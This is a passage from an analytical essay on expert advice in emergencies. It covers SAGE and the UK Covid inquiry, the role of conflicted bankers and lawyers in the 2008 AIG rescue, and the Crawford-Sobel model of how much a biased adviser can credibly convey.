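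Edmunds told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail, and spent too little time on them in early March, partly because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not said what they were trying to achieve or what they would refuse to do, so the scientists guessed cautiously, and their advice reflected a limit that ministers had never set.

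In April 2020 the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data specialist who worked with him, had attended SAGE meetings. Critics feared that scientists would adjust their advice in front of someone so close to the Prime Minister. Downing Street replied that the two men were not members and had attended to understand the debate. Writing about observers in general, Hallett accepts that officials from Downing Street and elsewhere could usefully report what they heard, provided decision makers still relied on SAGE's formal advice.

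Critics were right that a powerful observer can influence a meeting by raising an eyebrow, but keeping politics out also had a drawback. Vallance and Whitty were careful not to tell SAGE what ministers were discussing, which protected its independence but left the modellers to guess at it. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended its meetings, which gave participants a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

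Excluding Cummings from SAGE would not have kept him away from its chairs, Vallance and Whitty. On 14 March he wrote in a WhatsApp group with them, Johnson and the Health Secretary that measures had to start two or three weeks before hospitals reached their limit. Whitty replied that he broadly agreed with all four of Cummings's points. The political adviser was arguing for earlier action where SAGE's other experts could not see or correct him. A published record of who attended SAGE and what they said would address the critics' worry better than a ban.

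### "Following the science"

Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Johnson told the inquiry that he had already seen the limits of the phrase on 28 February, after a conversation with Whitty, because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle.

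Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, said decision makers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular choices. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that scientists advised and politicians then decided. That correctly describes the formal process, but most people watching a press conference would have concluded that the scientists had decided, particularly since scientific advisers stood next to ministers and nobody represented the other evidence.

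The phrase obscured who was accountable and may also have made the decisions worse. SAGE was waiting for ministers to set an aim, while ministers spoke as if SAGE's advice would supply one. If each side thinks the other is making the hard choice, the choice may not get made.

Scientists were also blamed for the way the government used their work. In autumn 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. A reasonable worst case describes the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, so it should not come true if the government acts. When the scenarios didn't come true, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction. Other advisers faced far worse. Whitty needed close police protection for nine months. Van-Tam's family received threats that their throats would be cut, and police asked him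 whether they would leave home for a few days.

### A rival SAGE

In spring 2020 David King, a former GCSA, set up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who offered public advice on the pandemic. Susan Michie, a University College London psychologist and member of the group who also advised the government through SPI-B, said it was formed mainly because of the secrecy around SAGE's membership, minutes and reports. Independent SAGE held its first public meeting on 4 May, the day the government published the names of SAGE participants. Vallance had pressed for publication from inside, and the first papers had come out on 20 March, so the rival group should not get full credit for opening up SAGE. But it let the public watch scientists argue about the evidence, and it proposed policies that the government was not offering.

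One of these was "zero Covid", a strategy of driving infections down until the virus no longer spread in the community. Critics charged that the group was mixing advice with campaigning, and that its name made it easy to confuse with SAGE. The complaint about the name was fair. The charge of campaigning is harder to assess, because whether to aim for zero Covid depends partly on evidence about transmission and partly on how much disruption people should accept. A group that recommends the policy is making both judgments, but its scientific reputation supports only its judgment of the evidence.

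In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Birch (2021) argued that official advisers should normally avoid recommending a particular policy, so that elected politicians stay accountable, but may do so in a grave emergency. On this view, SAGE's main error in early 2020 was to rely too heavily on one set of worst-case planning assumptions. If official advisers may sometimes recommend a policy, it is hard to object when outsiders with no privileged access to ministers do so, as long as they say which parts of their advice are science and which are preference.

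Independent SAGE was a weak check on the government because ministers could ignore it and choose other critics. On 20 September 2020 Johnson held a "challenge" meeting with Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, and scientists who disagreed with the official advice, including the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan. It is healthy for a prime minister to hear dissent, but one who picks his own dissenters can easily find some who support what he already wanted to do. Rival advice therefore works better if someone else selects it.

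### The case for SAGE

Much of the criticism of SAGE is that it didn't do other people's jobs. The Government Office for Science argued in a submission to the inquiry that people who doubted SAGE often misunderstood its purely advisory role. Hallett largely agreed, finding that SAGE had given high-quality advice under sustained pressure and needed no fundamental change.

The government designed SAGE for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed on top of their existing work. Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most. Two days is a substantial delay when cases double every three days, but Hallett thought it worthwhile for advice that several disciplines had tested.

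The Treasury was responsible for economic advice and did the job badly. It never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or the cost of not having one. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns for a reliable model, including how people would behave. But the Treasury did not use SPI-B, the group most likely to help it predict behaviour. In September 2020 a paper for the Chancellor advised him to push back strongly against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown and called its effects catastrophic, without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

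Officials considered creating an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the skills. This left ministers with plenty of scientific advice and little other analysis to weigh against it. Part of the trouble was that nobody else had done comparable work, although a reader of the published papers might conclude that scientists had too much influence.

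Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, were less forgiving than Hallett and complained that the inquiry never asked why SAGE's advisers had left mistaken assumptions unchallenged. Heneghan was one of the dissenters Johnson had consulted, so he is not a neutral judge of SAGE, but the question is a good one. The evidence about unstated aims and familiar experts partly answers it, but doesn't fully explain why people who could calculate the consequences of a three-day doubling time spent so long on a plan that could not work at that rate of growth.

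### What having no stake solves

Advisers can change their minds more easily when they have no product or share price to defend. When the doubling time turned out to be shorter than estimated, the modellers were telling ministers within days that London's hospitals would probably run out of intensive care beds whatever anyone did. Edmunds later criticised his own group's work in evidence to a public inquiry. An employee of a firm that had sold the government the original plan would have found it much harder to do either.

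Rules on conflicts of interest would not have caught the mistake, though. Under such rules, advisers declare a shareholding or leave the room when a client's business comes up, which does nothing to expose an assumption that everyone present shares. Trust may even make such errors harder to notice, because a minister knows to ask what a bank would gain from its estimate but has no obvious reason to ask the same of a group of unpaid professors.

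Hallett's remedies address this second problem. Besides the register of experts, she wanted clearer aims from government, stated levels of confidence and a range of options for ministers. Ball, a science writer, thinks she should have gone further and recommended more independence for SAGE. That would help only if it changed what the scientists felt free to study. SAGE was already independent enough to tell ministers that hundreds of thousands of people might die, but it also needed to be free to model a lockdown without first guessing whether ministers would accept one.

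## How governments relied on bankers in 2008

Unlike the scientists on SAGE, who had nothing to sell, the bankers who advised the US government on AIG in September 2008 had billions of dollars at stake in the government's decision. Officials knew that nearly every large bank did business with AIG, but they relied on the bankers because they had hardly anyone else to ask.

AIG was mostly an ordinary insurer, with 76 million customers and more than $1 trillion in assets. One subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects regular fees and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a third party fails to pay its debts. Many of the swaps covered securities backed by subprime mortgages. If those securities fell in value, or if a rating agency lowered AIG's credit rating, AIG had to give the swap buyers cash as collateral. In the summer of 2008,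 the buyers demanded tens of billions of dollars.

No public body knew how bad AIG's condition was. State regulators supervised its insurance companies separately. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank, and it concentrated on protecting that bank, which held well under 1% of the group's assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which later lent the rescue money, had no authority over AIG. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the New York Fed's examiners had long wanted to discuss AIG with the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the two held an introductory meeting on 11 August, five weeks before the rescue.

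### From Friday to Tuesday

The panel reconstructed the rescue from emails, visitor lists, testimony and interviews. On Friday 12 September, AIG's executives told Federal Reserve officials that the company had $8 billion in cash. The cash would last two weeks if AIG's credit rating held, but a downgrade could cost the company $18.6 billion within a week. That evening, a New York Fed employee warned colleagues that hedge funds were panicking and that every bank and dealer had exposure to AIG.

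Senior officials spent the weekend on Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was also about to fail, and left AIG to find its own money. JPMorgan Chase, which AIG had hired in late August, was advising the company. AIG's estimate of what it needed rose from $20 billion on Friday to $40 billion on Saturday evening, and to $50 billion or $60 billion by Sunday evening; recollections differ on the Sunday figure. Warren Buffett found the company "too complicated" to invest in. Robert Willumstad, AIG's chief executive, thought he could raise about $30 billion if the government assured investors that AIG would survive, but officials told him there would be no government solution.

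The heads of the big banks were at the New York Fed that weekend to discuss Lehman. A senior New York Fed official later testified that two of them had given assurances that the private sector would find a solution for AIG. The two bankers gave up nothing by offering these assurances, which gave officials a reason to keep working on Lehman. On Sunday evening officials summoned JPMorgan to a meeting about AIG. AIG asked to attend and was told it was not invited.

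Lehman announced its bankruptcy shortly after midnight on Monday. Later that morning Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, called Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, and asked him to assemble a team to work on a private rescue of AIG. At about 11 a.m. bankers from Goldman, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley met AIG and several public officials at the New York Fed. The government had taken on Morgan Stanley as its own adviser. Geithner opened the meeting by playing down or ruling out public money (accounts differ) and then left. Officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury stayed, but one person in the room told the panel that JPMorgan and Goldman largely ran the meeting.

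The bankers examined AIG's finances at its headquarters and at some point drew up terms for a $75 billion loan. The panel could not establish which other banks they asked to contribute, or whether any agreed. That afternoon the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered about $20 billion of new demands for cash. When the group met again just after 7 p.m., the bankers felt the problem was too big for private banks to solve in the time left.

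At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, New York Fed officials heard that the private loan had failed. Soon after 3 a.m. their staff sent Geithner a memo saying that an AIG bankruptcy could do more damage than Lehman's. Later that morning Geithner spoke by phone with Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary. They decided that lending to AIG was better than letting it go bankrupt. By about 3:30 p.m. AIG had the terms in writing, and at 4:42 p.m. Geithner and Paulson called Willumstad to say that the company could accept them or file for bankruptcy, and that he would lose his job. New York Fed security staff collected share certificates worth billions of dollars from AIG's headquarters as collateral for the loan and walked them back through lower Manhattan. At 9 p.m. the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion loan.

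The New York Fed took the bankers' $75 billion plan, added $10 billion as a cushion, and kept their demand for 79.9% of AIG's shares. Two banks that had declined to lend to AIG therefore wrote most of the terms of the public loan. Those terms were harsh for AIG's shareholders and favorable to the government as a lender. But the plan required no concessions from the banks that the loan would enable AIG to pay. The people drafting it had no reason to propose any, since Goldman was one of AIG's largest swap customers.

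### A choice of two

Officials later described a "binary choice" between bankruptcy and a full rescue. The panel listed other options. Public and private lenders could have shared the loan, or the Federal Reserve could have guaranteed part of a private one. The Fed could also have made a short-term loan while asking Congress for powers to wind AIG down, or lent on condition that some of AIG's creditors accept less than they were owed.

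Officials had pressed private firms to fund a rescue before. In 1998 the New York Fed brought together the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and they rescued it with their own money, which they later recovered. In 2008 officials hoped private firms would rescue AIG in the same way, but asked only two banks to organise the effort. The panel thought officials should have assembled a larger group, including the European banks that were among AIG's biggest trading partners and had good reason to help.

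Some of the alternatives look weaker on inspection. The government could not have let AIG Financial Products fail and saved the rest of AIG, because the parent company had guaranteed about $54 billion of the subsidiary's debt. The panel accepted that the parent would have failed too. Forcing creditors to take a loss might have led the rating agencies to declare a default, which the loan was meant to prevent. The New York Fed argued that any such condition would have left everyone unsure, during a panic, who would be paid. Geithner said it would have been inappropriate for a central banker to push firms into deals they did not want.

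The choice may have been nearly binary by Tuesday morning, but it was much less so on Friday. Officials lost most of the time in between waiting for a private solution that bankers had told them to expect. Geithner told the panel that he never thought the private talks were very likely to succeed. If so, it is odd that nobody spent Monday preparing a public loan with conditions.

The choice of lawyers also limited the options. Davis Polk & Wardwell, a large New York law firm, advised JPMorgan during the private talks. On Tuesday morning it told the New York Fed that the talks had failed, and within minutes it was advising the New York Fed and the Treasury on the public rescue. Its contract also allowed it to represent AIG's trading partners.

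The New York Fed had a sensible reason to use Davis Polk, which already knew the terms. Another firm would have had to learn them while AIG ran out of cash. But drafting a loan is a different job from working out what to demand in return for it. Martin Bienenstock, a bankruptcy lawyer at another firm, told the panel that it was "very plausible" that some creditors would have accepted discounts, and that a firm that routinely represented those creditors would find it awkward to devise ways of extracting them. The New York Fed did not consult AIG's bankruptcy lawyers or independent ones. It could have kept Davis Polk for the drafting and paid someone else to work out what to ask of the creditors.

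### Payment in full

Demands for collateral continued after the September loan. By early November AIG had only $24 billion left to draw, and on 10 November it was due to report a large loss that would probably bring another downgrade. It had spent October trying and failing to persuade its trading partners to cancel their swaps for cash.

The New York Fed asked BlackRock Solutions, the advisory arm of the asset manager BlackRock, for ways to get rid of the swaps. BlackRock presented three, and the New York Fed chose to buy the securities that the swaps insured. A new company, Maiden Lane III, which the New York Fed largely financed, paid the trading partners $27.1 billion for the securities. The partners also kept the collateral they had already received, including $22.5 billion that they got because of the government's support. The payment and collateral together gave them the full face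 value of securities that were worth far less on the market, and in return they cancelled the swaps.

The New York Fed did ask the banks for discounts, sending fairly junior officials who reminded them how much the rescue had helped them. UBS, a Swiss bank, offered to take 2% less if all the others did the same, but they did not. The New York Fed insisted on treating everyone equally, so one refusal was enough to spare the others a discount. It also believed that it could no longer threaten to let AIG go bankrupt after saving it in September. The panel pointed out that investors were less sure, since insurance against an AIG default cost more on 7 November than on the day of the rescue. The panel concluded that the New York Fed was "going through the motions".

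Goldman's position shows why polite requests were unlikely to work. It was the second-largest trading partner in the November deal, after the French bank Société Générale. A 2% discount would have cost it $280 million, but it said that it had nothing to lose from an AIG bankruptcy. It held about $8.2 billion of AIG's cash as collateral and had bought swaps from other firms that would pay out if AIG failed. Goldman gave the panel figures to support its claim but would not name the firms that had sold it the swaps, so the panel could not check whether those firms could have paid.

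If Goldman was right about its hedges, the popular story that the rescue saved it from ruinous losses on AIG is wrong, or at least incomplete. That would also make Goldman a strange choice to organise a private rescue in September, because it expected to be paid whether or not AIG survived and so had little reason to put its own money into saving it. The panel, however, thought it slightly disingenuous for Goldman to call itself neutral, since AIG's failure would have hurt the whole financial system.

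The panel's sharpest criticism of the November deal was that officials had given "wholly inadequate" attention to a plan that the New York Fed rejected. Under the plan, the New York Fed would have taken over AIG's side of the swaps. Because nobody doubted the Fed's ability to pay, the banks might have agreed to stop asking for collateral, which might have avoided paying them in full at the start. The panel did not say that the plan would have worked. The plan had legal difficulties, because the Federal Reserve may lend only against adequate collateral and swaps are hard to value.

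### The same firms in several roles

A handful of firms appear over and over in the panel's account, sometimes on different sides.

| Firm | Its own connection to the matter | What officials used it for |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | AIG's financial adviser and the lead bank on its $15 billion credit line | Organising the private rescue |
| Goldman Sachs | One of the largest buyers of AIG's swaps | Organising the private rescue |
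| Morgan Stanley | A smaller trading partner of AIG | Advising the government on the private rescue, and later acting as the New York Fed's banker on AIG |
| Davis Polk & Wardwell | JPMorgan's lawyers in the private talks | Advising the New York Fed and the Treasury on the public rescue |
| BlackRock | AIG's adviser on its mortgage exposure before the rescue | Proposing ways to end the swaps, then managing and selling the securities the New York Fed had financed |

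BlackRock is the hardest of these cases to judge. It had already studied AIG's mortgage exposure, so it could start work at once in November 2008, when speed mattered a lot, but it also had earlier advice to defend. By 2010 its largest shareholders included Bank of America and Barclays, which had received $4.5 billion and $7.0 billion when AIG used the government's support to repay firms that had borrowed securities from it. BlackRock told the panel that it kept its advisory arm walled off from the rest of the company. None of this is evidence that its advice was bad, but it does suggest that a firm with the right skills and no ties to AIG's trading partners would have been hard to find.

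GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit that Congress ordered, examined how the central bank had managed such contractors. The regional Reserve Banks awarded most of their 103 emergency contracts without competition, and they relied on contractors most heavily when rescuing single companies. Much of the money to pay them came from the companies receiving help or from the programmes' income. The bigger worry was that a firm managing assets for the central bank might learn about its plans while trading for other clients.

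The New York Fed dealt with this by writing protections into individual contracts. It required some firms to set up ethical walls, barriers meant to stop information passing between parts of a company. But it had no written guidance on which protections a contract should contain. It also made some of its inspections as late as twelve months into a contract, long after information about what a central bank intends to buy would have become worthless to a trader.

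The rules for the New York Fed's own staff had a similar gap. They did not specifically forbid employees from investing in certain nonbank companies, even though the New York Fed was now giving such companies emergency help. The New York Fed relied instead on the general federal law that makes some conflicts of interest a crime. GAO thought this might not be enough to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The people who wrote the rules did not foresee that the New York Fed would rescue an insurance company. Any emergency body that takes on a new job is likely to have similar gaps in its ethics rules.

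### Paulson and Goldman Sachs

Paulson had run Goldman Sachs until 2006. On joining the government he sold his shares in the bank and agreed to keep out of matters specifically involving it. In August 2009 the New York Times reported that on 17 September 2008, the day after the AIG rescue, he obtained waivers releasing him from that promise. It also reported, citing his official calendars, that he and Blankfein spoke some two dozen times during the week of the rescue, far more often than he spoke to other Wall Street chiefs.

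The reason for the waivers is fairly clear. The price of insurance against a default by Goldman or Morgan Stanley had soared overnight, and a Treasury Secretary who could not discuss either of the last two big independent investment banks would have been little use. Their timing is more awkward, because on 16 September, without a waiver, Paulson had already joined the call on which officials decided to save AIG and helped deliver the terms to its chief executive.

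Whether he needed a waiver for that depends on how one reads his promise. The loan was to AIG rather than Goldman, and the Federal Reserve was making it, but Goldman was one of the firms that AIG owed most. A conflict rule that covers only the company named in a decision will leave out many others who gain from it, and in a bank rescue those others may gain the most.

The calls are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calendars show how often Paulson and Blankfein spoke but not what they said. Paulson may have been doing a friend a favour, or he may have been gathering information about the markets that officials could not find out for themselves. It matters more that he called one bank so much more than the others, because even if he wanted only information, he was getting a large share of it from one place.

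In September 2008 the New York Times reported that Goldman's Lloyd Blankfein was the only Wall Street chief executive at the New York Fed meeting on AIG on 15 September, but it later corrected this to say that he was one of the chief executives there. The official record fits the correction better but doesn't settle the matter. The panel found that JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley also attended, but it did not establish who led each bank's team. Goldman was one of the two firms running the discussion. Paulson was back in Washington by then.

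Goldman had another link to the rescue through Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board of directors while serving as a Goldman director. He testified that he had played no part in the decisions on AIG and that such boards are mostly advisory. The panel's staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and found no evidence of a concerted effort to help friends and former colleagues. This is a substantial finding in officials' favour, especially since the panel was otherwise very critical of them. It blamed them for treating conflicts of interest as a detail that could wait until the financial system was safe.

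### What a link to Geithner was worth

Acemoglu and colleagues compared the share prices of connected financial firms with those of other financial firms after the news of Geithner's nomination as Treasury Secretary in November 2008. They counted a firm as connected if its executives had met him during 2007 or 2008, or if they sat on non-profit boards with him. A third, cruder measure was whether the firm had its headquarters in New York City.

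The connected firms gained about 6% more after one day and 12% more after ten, and the results were similar on all three measures, though weaker on the New York one. Geithner knew the biggest and most troubled banks, which had the most to gain from any competent Treasury Secretary. But the gap remained when the researchers compared firms of similar size, profitability and debt, and allowed for how badly each had suffered that autumn. They also found that events that simply helped the financial sector, such as the AIG rescue, had not favoured the connected firms in the same way.

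Acemoglu and colleagues reject the idea that investors expected Geithner to do favours for people he knew, because even his harshest critics never suggested that he was corrupt and he had passed up many chances to take a lucrative job in finance. Investors may instead have expected policies that would suit these firms, because years of contact with Wall Street had led Geithner to see things its way. James Kwak, one of the researchers, describes this process in his work on cultural capture. But he and his colleagues point out that a general sympathy for big banks should have helped a similar bank that Geithner did not know just as much.

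They prefer a third explanation, that investors expected him to rely on a small circle he already trusted for both staff and advice during the crisis. Even honest advice from these people would benefit their firms, because people tend to believe that what is good for their firm is good for the country. An earlier study had estimated the value of personal ties to Dick Cheney, the former vice president, at zero, which would make sense if connections matter mainly when officials have unusual freedom to act.

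This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it largely by ruling out the others. Share prices cannot show whom Geithner called or what they told him. Investors could also have believed more than one of the explanations at once. Geithner might have understood the particular business of the firms he met most often, which would have made him more likely to design a policy that worked for them. That would also be a kind of cultural capture, and comparing firms of similar size would not rule it out.

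### The UK Treasury

The UK Treasury went into the crisis with very little expertise of its own. A 2012 review of its response, led by Sharon White, a senior Treasury official, found that only a handful of staff had been working on financial stability beforehand and that turnover was high. When staff who have worked on bank failures move to another policy area, they take a lot of useful knowledge with them.

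When the UK Treasury decided to put public money into the banks in October 2008, it turned to investment bankers for advice, including teams from Credit Suisse and UBS. It announced the plan on 8 October and five days later committed £37 billion to Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS. About a week after the announcement, UBS itself needed help from the Swiss state. Robin Budenberg, one of the UBS bankers who had advised on the plan, later ran the company that managed the government's bank shares.

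This arrangement was better than the one in New York in at least one respect. The Treasury's main advisers did not work for the three banks that received the money, so they could argue for harsh terms without directly hurting their own employers. They did have an interest in keeping the banking system alive, but they shared it with everyone who had a bank account. The arrangement was less good at supplying a second opinion. An official who has never dealt with a failing bank can hire someone who has, but will struggle to judge whether the advice is good.

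A dozen experienced officials could have asked the bankers harder questions, even though they could not have replaced them, because the bankers knew what investors would accept that week. Those officials would have cost very little compared with £37 billion.

### "Nobody else understood the contracts"

The defence of the bankers' role is strong. US officials said they needed Wall Street insiders who knew AIG, which would have run out of money by Wednesday 17 September. The panel accepted that a private rescue would have been difficult and "perhaps impossible", and that nobody could really put themselves in the place of people making such decisions in the middle of the night.

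The bankers had to be there, but their own understanding was limited. Officials said the private talks failed partly because the banks could not work out how much cash AIG needed.

The government also got its money back, so the officials who had said the loan was sound turned out to be right. In June 2010, when the panel reported, the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion on AIG. But in December 2012 the Treasury sold its last shares in the company and announced that it and the Federal Reserve had made a combined profit of $22.7 billion on commitments of about $182 billion.

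Officials did not follow the bankers on the most expensive judgment of the week, the loan to AIG, and the public made a profit. One bank in the private talks told the panel that the banks had thought AIG's assets too weak to support the loan. Officials lent against the same assets a few hours later. They did have advantages that the banks lacked, since a central bank can wait years for prices to recover, and its support itself made AIG's businesses worth more.

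A profit on the loan does not show that AIG's trading partners had to receive full payment, since the profit would have been larger if they had accepted a discount. Nor does it justify the risk that the public took, because the loan could have lost money. The panel worried most that banks and investors, having seen the government pay everyone in full, would expect the same in later crises and take less care about whom they dealt with.

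The shortage of time explains why officials called JPMorgan and Goldman and why Davis Polk drafted the loan, but not why Geithner left two banks with so much at stake in charge of the Monday meeting. On Sunday afternoon, his staff had sent him a list of the firms with the largest known exposures to AIG. The list was incomplete, but checking it for the two banks' names would have taken only a few minutes.

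## How much an adviser with a stake can credibly convey

Officials in 2008 knew that the bankers advising them on AIG had a stake in the answer, but not how much of the advice to believe. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*, using a simple model in which an informed adviser talks to a decision maker and both know that they want slightly different things. They showed that the adviser can credibly give a rough answer but not an exact one. The answer becomes rougher as the two parties' interests diverge, and beyond a certain point it is worthless.

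### The model

Suppose again that a gas pipeline has ruptured near a town, and an official must set the pressure for the rest of the line, from 0 (shut) to 1 (full pressure). The state is the pressure the official would choose with all the facts. The official knows only that every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while an engineer from the company that operates the line knows the state exactly. The engineer can send any message without expense or penalty, and nobody can check it. The official then sets the pressure.

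The operator loses money on gas it can't deliver, so it wants a higher pressure than the official does, by a fixed amount b, called the bias. If the state is 0.40 and b is 0.05, the official wants 0.40 and the operator wants 0.45. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual pressure and the one it wants, so for a state t and a pressure y, the official loses (y − t)² and the operator loses (y − t − b)². The official knows b, and the engineer argues for what the operator wants.

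An adviser's bias is the distance between the decision it prefers and the one the decision-maker prefers, so an adviser with a large stake can still have a small bias. A second rupture might bankrupt the operator, for example, in which case it would want to avoid one about as much as the town does.

### Why only rough answers survive

If the official believed exact figures, an engineer who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. But the official knows the engineer's bias and would subtract 0.05, so the engineer would report 0.50, and the official would have to subtract more. Exact reports therefore become uninformative. In practice, the exaggeration usually sounds like a statement of fact. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an interventionist adviser tells the president that a particular conflict is very serious, without mentioning a general preference for intervention.

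Now suppose the engineer can say only "low", "medium" or "high", where low means below 0.13, medium means 0.13 to 0.47, and high means above 0.47. The official's best response is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. If the state is 0.40, the operator would like a response of 0.45. The truthful "medium" produces 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for the operator, while "high" produces 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the engineer tells the truth.

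At each cut-off c, the engineer must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Otherwise the engineer would gain by misreporting some states on one side of it. If the range below c has length A and the range above has length B, the official's two responses are c − A/2 and c + B/2. The operator's preferred pressure, c + b, must lie halfway between them, at c + (B − A)/4, so B must equal A + 4b.

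Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b at 0.05, the ranges are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 long. The engineer's message is most precise when it is least welcome to the operator, which fits how people commonly give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest.

The same rule limits the number of messages. If the lowest range has length d, then N ranges have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. With b at 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three can work. Two messages require b to be below 0.25, because at 0.25 the lowest range has length zero. At 0.25 or above, the engineer is left with a single message, which conveys nothing, and the official can do no better than setting the pressure at 0.5 without asking.

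Crawford and Sobel proved that reports take the form of ranges under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was right.

### What vagueness costs

With no advice, the official chooses 0.5 and has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The three messages cut this to about 0.016. In units of pressure, the typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.13. So advice from a source with a known bias is well worth having, even though it leaves out most of the detail.

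The operator doesn't gain from its bias either. Because the official always chooses the middle of the reported range, the average pressure equals the average state, as it would if the operator had no bias. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) explains that the adviser's expected loss is the decision maker's loss plus b², so both sides prefer more informative communication. An official who knows the bias loses detail, whereas in the usual picture of capture a firm's advice tilts decisions its way. Decisions do tilt that way if the official underestimates the bias or doesn't know about it.

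Communication can fail even when the bias is small. If the official ignores the engineer, the engineer has no reason to say anything useful, and then the official is right to ignore the engineer. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that this gets worse when finding the answer takes effort, because an adviser who expects to be ignored won't look for it. Company experts may therefore behave like lobbyists because an emergency body treats them all that way.

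There are some theoretical reasons to expect more informative advice. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that assumes higher states lead to higher messages and higher decisions. Under that assumption, either a tiny penalty for lying or a tiny chance that each side is straightforward is enough to leave only the most informative pattern in the pipeline example.

### Handing over the decision

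If the official let the operator set the pressure, it would always be 0.05 too high, but the squared error would be only 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error from listening to the operator's advice. The official would accept a small, predictable bias but would get the full benefit of what the operator knows. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that handing over the decision is better than listening to advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision maker's own uncertainty.

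*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works out the best form of handover for the same case. The adviser chooses freely up to a cap of 1 − b, or 0.95 in the example. The formulas give the following squared errors for different biases.

| Bias (b) | Most messages that can work | Error after listening | Error after handing over | Error after handing over with a cap |
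|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The cap hardly matters when the adviser's bias is small. At a bias of 0.30, handing over the decision without a cap is worse than ignoring the adviser, but handing it over with a cap is still much better than ignoring them. Once the bias reaches 0.5, it is best to fix the decision in advance and not consult the adviser.

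The result depends on the official knowing that the bias is small and fixed, and having no other way to check what the engineer says. It therefore does not mean that ministers should let companies run emergencies. In a real emergency the official may not even know which way the adviser leans, as the dispute over Goldman's stake in AIG showed.

The handover also has to be binding. If the operator sets the pressure at 0.45, the official can work out that the state is 0.40 and will want to correct the pressure. An operator that expects this will ask for more, and the exaggeration starts again. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably for a similar reason, since an adviser who fears a veto proposes what the decision maker will accept. A minister probably could not credibly promise to stay out while a town was in danger.

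Letting the expert make the decision also changes what the expert tries to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn about the decision each side would prefer. An expert who will make the decision learns only what the expert's own side needs. An expert who has to persuade someone else expects such one-sided information to be discounted, and in some cases looks for information equally useful to both sides. In those cases, listening to the expert works better than handing over the decision. This seems relevant to an emergency in which a company's engineers choose which tests to run overnight and have time for only a few.

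Many emergency decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to evacuate a street. For these, *Accept or Reject* finds that a decision maker with no independent information gets the same outcome by listening to the adviser as by letting the adviser decide. The adviser recommends approving all the good projects and some of the bad ones, and the decision maker still does best to follow the recommendation. The more biased the adviser, the more bad projects the decision maker approves. So an official who formally makes a yes-or-no decision, but has only one source of advice, may have little real control over it.

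### Someone in between

In the UK, the GCSA stands between the experts and ministers. Goltsman and colleagues found that, in the model, a neutral go-between who only passes on or censors the adviser's messages adds nothing, since the adviser could have done that directly. A go-between can help by sometimes giving a low recommendation after a high report. The decision maker then responds to low recommendations with a somewhat higher pressure, so an engineer with bad news has less reason to exaggerate. This works better than back-and-forth conversation only when the bias is between 0.125 and 0.5. A real chief scientist is unlikely to randomise advice in a crisis, and is useful mainly for being able to tell when an engineer's claim makes no sense, which the model leaves out.

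A biased go-between may be more practical. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior's filtering can make the junior's reports more informative, and for some levels of disagreement the minister does better this way than by letting the junior decide.

### Evidence that the official can check

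The engineer's problem so far has been that anyone can say "0.45". In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied the opposite case, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie (Kartik, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*).

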